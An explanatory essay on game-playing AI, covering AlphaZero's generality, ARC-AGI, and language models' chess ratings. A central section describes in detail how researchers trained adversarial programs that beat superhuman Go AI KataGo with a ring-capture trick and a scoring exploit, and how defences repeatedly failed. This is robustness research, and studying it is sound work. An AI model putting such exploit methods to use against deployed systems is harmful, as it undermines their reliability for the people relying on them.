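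AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with each move. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, when it could already handle much subtler parts of the game. It also rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals memorise, then dropped some of them for its own variations. So a Go program may lack knowledge that every human player of its strength has. Other superhuman programs have lost to a strategy simple enough for amateurs to use.

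### The method and the trained networks

The AlphaZero method produced programs that play chess, shogi and Go, but no single trained program played all three. The team started a new network from random settings for each game, so nothing the chess network had learned about sacrifices or planning was available to the Go network. The chess network could not take in a Go position, because its input described an 8 by 8 board with six kinds of piece.

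The method was very general. The three runs used the same search, the same type of network and almost the same settings. The main exception was the amount of random variation in the practice games, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves. To learn a new game, AlphaZero needed only the rules, a suitable format for describing the board and another training run, whereas Deep Blue would have needed a new hand-made evaluation function.

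In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a study of nine rule changes to chess. In one variant players could not castle, and in another they could capture their own pieces. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant and used the resulting games to judge which rules made for interesting chess. This is strong evidence that the method is general, since nobody had expert knowledge of these variants to build into it.

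It is weaker evidence that the trained networks are narrow. A grandmaster who hears that castling is now illegal can play well straight away, whereas the researchers retrained AlphaZero completely. But they wanted the best possible play in each variant and weren't testing how well the ordinary chess network would play. It might have played reasonably well without castling, because the search would apply the new rules correctly even if the network's outputs were somewhat off. I would expect it to do much worse with pieces that move differently.

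KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, uses a single network that plays very well on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several sets of rules. Wu designed the network so that the same settings work on boards of different sizes, and trained it on all these variants. Such networks are therefore not limited to one exact game, and some of AlphaZero's rigidity came from how DeepMind set up the training. But all the variants KataGo trained on are forms of Go. Its results show that a network can share what it learns across closely related games when its training includes them, which is much less than using Go to get better at chess.

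### Progress towards general learning?

DeepMind presented AlphaZero as a step towards programs that learn for themselves from first principles. For Hassabis, games were always a means to that end. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that they had been the perfect proving ground for ideas about algorithms, and Fast Company Middle East (2026) quotes him calling them "a microcosm of something important in real life". This is the fruit fly argument again, but it is stronger than it was for chess in 1997 because DeepMind can point to uses of its methods outside games.

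The best example in the anniversary essay is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements by combining a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Hassabis also writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be critical for artificial general intelligence.

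His account of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, supports the claim less well. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment. It doesn't play against itself or search a tree of moves as AlphaGo did, so AlphaGo mostly gave the team experience with neural networks and the confidence to try.

AlphaProof could practise on its own and always find out whether it had succeeded, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, just as it can apply the rules of Go and count the score. Most real-life tasks lack such a checker, and nobody can write one for running a school or comforting a friend. The method seems to work well on problems where a machine can easily and reliably score an attempt, and those may be a large and valuable class without being most of what people do.

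Hassabis doesn't claim that the game programs were generally intelligent. He calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says that fundamental breakthroughs will need systems that connect different subjects. He thinks true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a move like AlphaGo's famous 37th.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaZero had a good deal of built-in structure, despite DeepMind's talk of a blank slate. People designed the tree search, so the program never had to discover that looking ahead is useful. They also chose a type of network that suits grids because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the board. For AlphaGo Zero, they also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position.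 Marcus concluded that such programs are evidence for built-in machinery, and that other problems would need other kinds.

DeepMind's own papers support much of this. They list the knowledge that the programs started with, including perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search used to work out the result of each move. AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much the search mattered. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest without searching. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

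Later programs kept the tree search but did without some of the other structure. AlphaZero didn't use rotations and reflections of the board, which chess doesn't allow, and still beat the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned its own model of how a game unfolds, so its search didn't need the rules to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games, again with separate training for each.

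I think Marcus is right about the blank slate, but I think this matters less than it first appears to, because people are also born with a great deal of structure. The important question is how widely the structure is useful. Thousands of chess features are useful only in chess, while looking ahead is useful almost anywhere, as long as one can predict the effects of one's actions. The rules of a board game make those predictions exact, but outside games, getting them right is often the hardest part of the problem.

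### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more basic objection to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough prior knowledge or practice, even if it learns very poorly. Deep Blue's builders wrote grandmasters' advice into its evaluation function, while DeepMind used millions of practice games. The resulting skill is weak evidence of a system's ability to deal with something new.

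He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Chollet gives a full mathematical version. Very roughly, a system earns for each task

difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

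and its intelligence is a weighted average of this over many tasks. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in Go, and one needs 200,000 games while the other needs 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, although a match between them would end in a draw.

The definition also distinguishes AlphaZero's training method from the networks it produces. A finished chess network no longer learns, so it has no learning efficiency to measure. The training method can learn a fair range of games, but slowly. This explains why some people saw a great advance in the same results that others saw as the work of a very narrow machine.

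One reasonable objection is that the quantities in the formula are very hard to measure, especially prior knowledge. Nobody knows how many games of practice would match what a human student's brain and childhood contribute to learning Go. Another objection is that a program can become much more efficient without becoming a very different kind of program. Few people would call KataGo fifty times as intelligent as comparable programs, though Wu reported that it needed about a fiftieth of their computation, thanks partly to general improvements and partly to aids specific to Go.

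In predicting how machines will affect the world, a system's skill may matter more than how it acquired that skill, but only for jobs that developers can prepare it for. A company can train a network once, at enormous cost, and then run thousands of copies. If those copies can do a job, the people who used to do it will hardly care that the network needed several hundred lifetimes of practice. When a task is new or changes every week, however, there is no time for millions of practice runs, so the ability to learn efficiently is useful in itself.

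### ARC-AGI

To go with his definition, Chollet built a test now called ARC-AGI. (It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions also known as ARC.) Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. Every task has its own rule, so practising one gives little direct help with the next. To hold prior knowledge roughly equal, Chollet designed the tasks to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

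For several years language models did badly at this. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got about 5%. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. In a separate study, about 1,700 people had averaged roughly 64% on the public evaluation tasks, which are similar but not identical to the ones o3 was given.

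By the definition behind the test, the score is only part of the result. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on most of the public practice tasks, and its best score cost thousands of dollars per task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since reported the cost per task next to each score. This makes it harder to overlook how much computation a model used to reach its score. But cost is only a stand-in for the efficiency Chollet had in mind, because it includes the computation used during the test but not the vast training beforehand.

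A second version of the test, with harder puzzles, came out in 2025. Its scores are also hard to interpret because they depend partly on the harness, the software around a model that presents the task, stores notes and decides when to try again. Late that year, a small company called Poetiq built a harness that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. This raised the model's score from about 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost per task. One can say that the harness drew out an ability the model already had, or that Poetiq's engineers supplied part of the method, much as DeepMind's engineers supplied AlphaZero with tree search. Newer models have scored well above 54%, which makes it more important to know what harness a model used.

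The third version puts the system into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and practised on millions of games, whereas a player here has to work out what the game is while playing it for the first time.

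## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

Go programs can fail in unfamiliar situations even in the one game they have trained on for years. David Wu's KataGo had played more than 50 million games against itself by 2022 and was far stronger than any professional. Researchers then built an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, although a novice could beat that opponent.

### Liberties and the ring

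In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, all its stones come off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the safest kind of group as one that would survive even if the opponent could play any number of consecutive moves. Groups usually achieve this by enclosing two separate empty points. The opponent can't play on either while the other is empty, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players often leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game, since the stones can't escape.

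Black starts the trap by placing a few stones that look dead where White will surround them. White's surrounding stones eventually link up into a closed ring, which Black slowly surrounds from outside. White can save the ring by capturing the stones in the middle, which opens up space there. Suppose White needs three moves to do this and Black needs eight to capture the ring. White can ignore Black's first four moves. After the fifth, Black needs only three more, so White must start capturing at once to finish first. KataGo's network treated the ring as safe, so the program kept playing elsewhere until it was too late.

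### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses, rather than against itself. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could give that network any position and see the output, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings.

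The adversary started from random settings and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for nobody. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Two people would normally have agreed that the stray stones were dead, so KataGo had arguably won. Wang and colleagues reply that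 it lost under the rules it had trained on. They then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against passing too early and trained a second adversary, which found the ring strategy.

KataGo loses a huge group of stones to the ring, so the result can't be dismissed as a quirk of scoring. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. With search, KataGo's strength depends on the number of visits, which are the simulations it runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman from about 128 visits. At 4,096 visits, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

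In one game that a strong player on the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary had opened so badly. From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves closing in on KataGo's ring. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that the analyst thought a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

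Search applies the rules exactly and detects any capture it reaches, and more of it helped KataGo somewhat. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and returned to the last position in each from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary trained against deeper search set longer traps. In 25 of its wins at 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games at the lower setting. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move even with a billion visits.

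The adversary plays poorly against other opponents. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used the trick much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the strong player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent.

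### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions he had picked by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type.

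| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
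| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a larger estimate of KataGo's training.)

All the adversaries in the table capture rings, but Tseng and colleagues also trained one that got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did less well against deeper search.

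In the repeated rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The next adversary then changed the ring's size, or the stones inside it, and won again. The researchers stopped at nine rounds because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the final one. But the training did give KataGo some protection when it searched more. A separate adversary, trained from an early starting point, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096.

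The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from the convolutional networks that KataGo and its rivals use. These networks analyse the board starting from small neighbourhoods of points. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might have no trouble with a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this type, which won two of three games against professionals and was, by their estimate, about as good as the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, with no training against this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

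Just fine-tuning that attack took nearly three quarters as much computation as training the transformer program, which had had little training by KataGo's standards. The result is still strong evidence that convolution isn't the sole cause. *ResTNet* (2024), which Tseng and colleagues cite, combined the two types of network and similarly reports that its program did better on ring positions but still made the mistake.

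### KataGo since 2024

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two newest adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the stone-giving adversary's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another ring adversary, the one that won 75% of its games against the May version. It needed only about a quarter as much fine-tuning as the previous one.

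KataGo also began to release larger and stronger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these because they would have had to rework their software. By 2026, KataGo's training had covered its known weaknesses for years and its networks had grown, but the results above don't show how the newer networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them. The record up to 2024 suggests that old attacks will fail and that someone willing to spend the computing power to train a new one has a fair chance of success. Shih and colleagues, writing in late 2025, still list the KataGo attacks among the imperfections of programs like AlphaZero, though they didn't run any attacks themselves.

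### Strength and reliability

Elo ratings break down here. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500 on a list where the best human player had 3,845. An opponent that beats it 97% of the time should be about 600 points higher still. This would put the adversary above 5,100, and a novice can beat it. Ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. (The estimate of 4,500 relies on the same assumption, but nobody doubts that KataGo normally beats professionals.)

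A rating summarises results against the opponents a program usually meets. Suppose KataGo loses every game in which a large ring appears, and this happens in one ordinary game in 10,000. Its win rate drops by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But an opponent who can bring about a ring in nearly every game will beat the same program nearly every time. Researchers therefore distinguish average-case performance (how well a system does in the situations it typically meets) from worst-case performance (how well it does in the situations hardest for it).

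KataGo's average-case performance was real. Professionals and amateurs had played and studied with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses earlier. A weakness like this hardly matters to someone who wants advice on an opening, but it matters a great deal if other people gain when the system fails, or if a single rare failure can do great harm, as with a self-driving car.

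Self-play can expose such weaknesses because each side wins by exploiting the other's mistakes. Researchers can prove that some idealised versions of it lead to a strategy nobody can exploit. But KataGo practised against another KataGo with the same misjudgement. A player that doesn't see that a ring is in danger won't try to capture one, so the practice games rarely exposed the mistake.

### What the network had learned about groups

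To test whether the ring itself caused the error, Wang and colleagues took a position from a game between a person and KataGo and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The score changed by at most a point. Every group had as many liberties as before, the same groups were alive or dead, and the best next moves were the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

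Wu's hypothesis is that the network works out a group's liberties by passing information along the stones. On a ring, it can't tell when the information has come back to where it started, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and judges the group very safe. This fits KataGo's extreme confidence, but the transformer result is evidence against the version that blames convolution alone. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

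On either account, the network had learned something that matches the idea of a safe group on the shapes common in self-play but not on rings, much like a shortcut on an exam. The later defences are stronger evidence for this than the first attack. By 2024 KataGo had trained on many examples of rings, so they were no longer simply unfamiliar, but the error still came back after small changes inside the ring that would not affect how a person defended it.

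KataGo may still have had some concept of a group, since it judges ordinary groups better than any professional and its training on rings carried over to some new ones. But what it had learned did not apply to exactly the same positions as the human concept, and no ordinary match had shown where the two differed.

Go programs make other mistakes that a much weaker human player would avoid. Shih and colleagues mention that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which are diagonal chases. A ladder involves almost no choices, but it can run for dozens of moves and depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. To address this, Wu added a hand-written routine to KataGo that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. He also gave the network liberty counts, because programs sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured.

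Wang and colleagues built another such position by hand. Black can always win it by reconnecting two groups whenever White threatens to cut between them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time, perhaps because one mistake anywhere in the long sequence loses the game. Hand-written fixes work for ladders, but people can write them only for weaknesses they already know about.

### Would a person fall for it?

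The earlier doubts about Go as a test of intelligence concerned abilities outside the game, such as reading a sentence. KataGo's losses show that a program can play Go at a superhuman level and still lack a basic skill within the game. Any person who could beat the world's best players could also tell that a surrounded ring of stones was in danger, so a human professional's results would be excellent evidence of that skill, but KataGo's results were not.

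Even experts have blind spots in their own subject. Shih and colleagues ran a program that searches for proofs on problems from a well-known book by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun. For one problem, the book gives a single correct first move, but the program showed that another move also works. (The program itself misjudged the value of rare patterns.) So having a blind spot doesn't distinguish KataGo from a person. A more promising difference is that a person can usually see such a trap once somebody has explained it.

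Tseng and colleagues claim that an amateur could defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". They support this by analyzing the positions. Against the rings, a player can capture the stones in the middle first, since these have few liberties and cannot escape. The Go advice is convincing, but a strong player's opinion that a move is easy is weaker evidence than a count of how many amateurs find it.

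The adversary's games on the public server come closer to such a count, and its low rank shows that ordinary players beat it without having its strategy explained to them. But these games are poor evidence that people have fewer weaknesses than KataGo. The adversary had trained to beat KataGo, and it predicted its human opponents' moves as though they were KataGo's. Nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of a person to look for a way to beat them, but such a search might well find a strange strategy that worked every time.

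There is better evidence that people learn faster from a correction. Pelrine learned the attack from game records and adapted it to programs the adversary had rarely beaten, and other players then learned it too. KataGo needed months of extra training to resist the first adversary, and the improvement didn't reliably carry over to slightly different rings. But the comparison is uneven, because these people were attacking and KataGo was defending. A fairer test would be to explain the trap once to a group of amateurs, show them rings from the later adversaries and count how many rings they save.

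Even then, the amateurs would have an advantage unrelated to Go, because someone can tell them to watch the liberties of the ring and they will know what to look for. KataGo takes in only the board, the recent moves and the rules in force, so Wu could not explain the problem to it and could only give it more examples.

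## How general-purpose language models play chess

Unlike KataGo, a general-purpose language model can take in an explanation in plain English, recite the rules of chess, discuss an opening and write a program that plays the game. But the model itself plays far worse than specialised engines, and in 2025 most language models could not reliably beat an opponent that picked its moves at random.

### A chess game as text

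To play, the model needs the position in writing. Many tests use Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The starting position is

rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1

where "w" means that White is to move and "KQkq" that both sides may still castle. The model answers with a move such as e2e4, which takes the pawn in front of White's king two squares forward. The fifth row then changes from 8 to 4P3, and the seventh from PPPPPPPP to PPPP1PPP. Squares that touch on the board can be far apart in this text, so working out what a rook attacks along a column means counting through several rows.

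The model plays without help from a chess engine, so the harness that runs the game needs a rule for illegal moves. On the public leaderboard chessbenchllm, the model gets a board drawn in characters, the position in FEN notation, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It may try again after an illegal move, but a second illegal move forfeits the game. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave the model no history but let it ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. The model lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or went ten exchanges without moving.

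### The Game Arena tournament

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened Game Arena, where general-purpose models play games against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues that games have a clear winner and get harder as opponents improve, so scores should not reach a ceiling. It concedes that the chess engine Stockfish would beat every general-purpose model.

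OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first event, a knockout tournament for eight models from six companies. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a preview on Chess.com, warned that language models had made illegal moves and resigned for absurd reasons. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced.

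Seven four-game matches make at most 28 games, so the organisers based their ranking on a much larger series. Google had announced over a hundred matches between every pair of models, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organisers as saying at least 40. The models had only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. The organisers put o3 at a human rating of about 1686 and xAI's Grok 4 at 1395, both ordinary ratings for club players. An engine needs an estimated rating of 3000 to enter the main computer chess championship.

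By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) says that language models narrow down the possible moves by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do. Kelly's evidence is that the models' written reasoning mentions familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This is weak evidence of how they choose moves, because a model can write the same phrases about a bad move. Saplin found that early models could comment soundly on their moves but won no games against an opponent that moved at random.

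### The newest ratings

The chessbenchllm leaderboard has more recent figures. Its ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess, a free chess site. The selected entries below are from mid-November 2026, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets where listed.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
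| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random mover | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 | 100% |
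| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |

The best models are now as strong as good club players, though 13 games are too few to say which of them is best. GPT-4o can finish below a player that chooses legal moves at random, because that player never makes an illegal move. Even a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time has about an 18% chance of trying at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, if errors are independent.

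The amount of reasoning a model does can greatly affect how well it plays. chessbenchllm rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 on its high reasoning setting and 623 on medium, each based on more than 30 games. But more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 is rated 378 on high and 523 on low.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that writes no reasoning before it answers, has a slightly higher chess rating than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far more capable at almost everything else. A plausible explanation is that the older model's training text contained many recorded games, but outsiders can't check this. The result is hard to reconcile with Google's claim that success at games is a robust signal of "general problem-solving intelligence".

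Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated language models by having each play 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose games often cost more than $15 each, was rated 2071, about the same as Stockfish when it could examine only 100 positions per move (2085). Stockfish was rated 2597 with 1,000 positions per move and 2838 with 3,000, and in normal use it examines millions a second.

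Bhaskar and colleagues also tested single moves, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected score by at least ten percentage points. In 1,000 positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a mistake 86.8% of the time. At that rate, it would make about five mistakes in a 40-move game, and one is enough for a strong engine to win.

### Why the ratings disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 in one of these sources and 1587 in the other. Ratings for o3 vary more. Game Arena's organisers estimated 1686, chessbenchllm lists 1334, and Kolasani and colleagues measured 758 with o3 on its low reasoning setting.

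Each source takes the ratings of a few opponents as fixed and calculates the rest from game results. Kolasani and colleagues used an engine with Chess.com ratings, and the other two sources used engines with Lichess ratings. Chess.com and Lichess have separate pools of players, and the LLM Chess leaderboard, which grew out of the same project as Kolasani's paper, carries a warning against comparing ratings across pools.

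The two lists differ by more than their starting points, so adding a constant to one doesn't convert it to the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 130 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues but 591 points ahead on chessbenchllm. A 130-point lead means Gemini would be expected to score about 68% against GPT-5.6 Sol, while a 591-point lead means about 97%. The two tests used different prompts and opponents, and with so few games, chance could have a large effect on the ratings.

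A chess rating can depend as much on the kind of opponent as on the site. Google DeepMind trained a chess network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that plays without any search. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Lichess (Blitz)* lists its rating as 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Another example is Maia-1100, a small network that imitates weak human players. It is rated 1628 on chessbenchllm but 2220 in the pool of *ChessArena* (2025), according to Wizwand's *SOTA Chess benchmarks and papers with code*. The maintainer of chessbenchllm expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings imply, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. This worry is reasonable, given the games against KataGo.

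Puzzles let models and people be tested on the same questions. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move, so models could not have memorised the answers. At its publication in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the two weakest solved 47% and 40%. Those 20 puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, so the people's lead over the model was probably larger than the difference in scores.

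### Losing track of the board

Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by breaking the rules of the exchange, for example by making illegal moves. The reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% that way. Only o3, on its medium setting, won every game.

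The models could retrieve the board and the legal moves at any time, so failure to track the pieces can't explain all of this. GPT-4o followed the instructions throughout and still drew 90% of its games, most of which lasted nearly the maximum length. It made legal moves but rarely managed to checkmate an opponent that gave its pieces away.

A chess player has to keep track of the position and choose a good move. *Tracking vs. Deciding* models playing strength as limited by the weaker of these two abilities. Its experiments used small networks trained only on chess. Making the network larger improved tracking, and giving more weight to strong players' games in training improved its choice of moves. The final network reached a rating of 2570 in very fast games on Lichess.

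General-purpose models have often been weak at keeping track of the board. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) compared the legal moves in the position a model predicted with those in the true position. By this measure, misplacing a queen, which can change twenty possible moves, counts for more than misplacing a pawn, which may change one. They found that models had trouble keeping a coherent picture of the board over long sequences. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) report similar failures in *ChessQA*, from a test in which models had to work out the position that a list of moves leads to.

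Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found problems even when models had the full position. They asked six models from late 2025 to evaluate pairs of equivalent positions. In one test, they removed the pawns, which move in only one direction, and rotated the board by 180 degrees. This rotation is the same as viewing the board from the other side of the table, so it doesn't change who is winning.

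All six models did badly. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other, about the value of a bishop. Even with this generous margin, the share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% to 10.6% across the models. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 of those refusals, the output wrongly stated that one side had more than one king. But when Hu and colleagues gave the models illegal boards, some with two white kings, DeepSeek's model evaluated more than half of them.

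The models were more consistent when the board was mirrored from left to right than when it was rotated, and the best model was consistent on 76% of mirrored pairs. Rotation reverses the whole description of the board, while mirroring reverses only the order within each row. Rotation also put White's king on one of the two rows farthest from its usual place in 444 of the 500 positions. The models seem to have relied partly on where pieces normally stand.

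Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so newer models that write out the board step by step may do much better. The positions were also unusual because they came from random moves. Earlier studies that Hu and colleagues cite found that the chess engine Stockfish also sometimes evaluated equivalent positions differently, though much less often when it searched deeper. But an engine keeps an exact record of the board, so it never places a king where there isn't one.

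### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton presented Queen. It combines SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by AlphaZero's method. The Leela network plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. New connecting layers let the language model use Leela's internal numbers for each of the 64 squares while it writes its answer.

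The connecting layers were first trained on questions that a program could answer, such as which pieces stand on a given column or which could give check. Later questions covered the same things for the position after up to eight more moves. The model was then trained on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. After this training, its rating was 1782.

Queen then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each, it picked three promising moves and analysed the positions they led to, and another language model merged the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out explanations with worse moves than Queen's own, and Queen trained on the rest. This resembles AlphaZero's training, except that Queen learned from explanations instead of move probabilities. After the last round, Queen was rated 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast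 games on Lichess.

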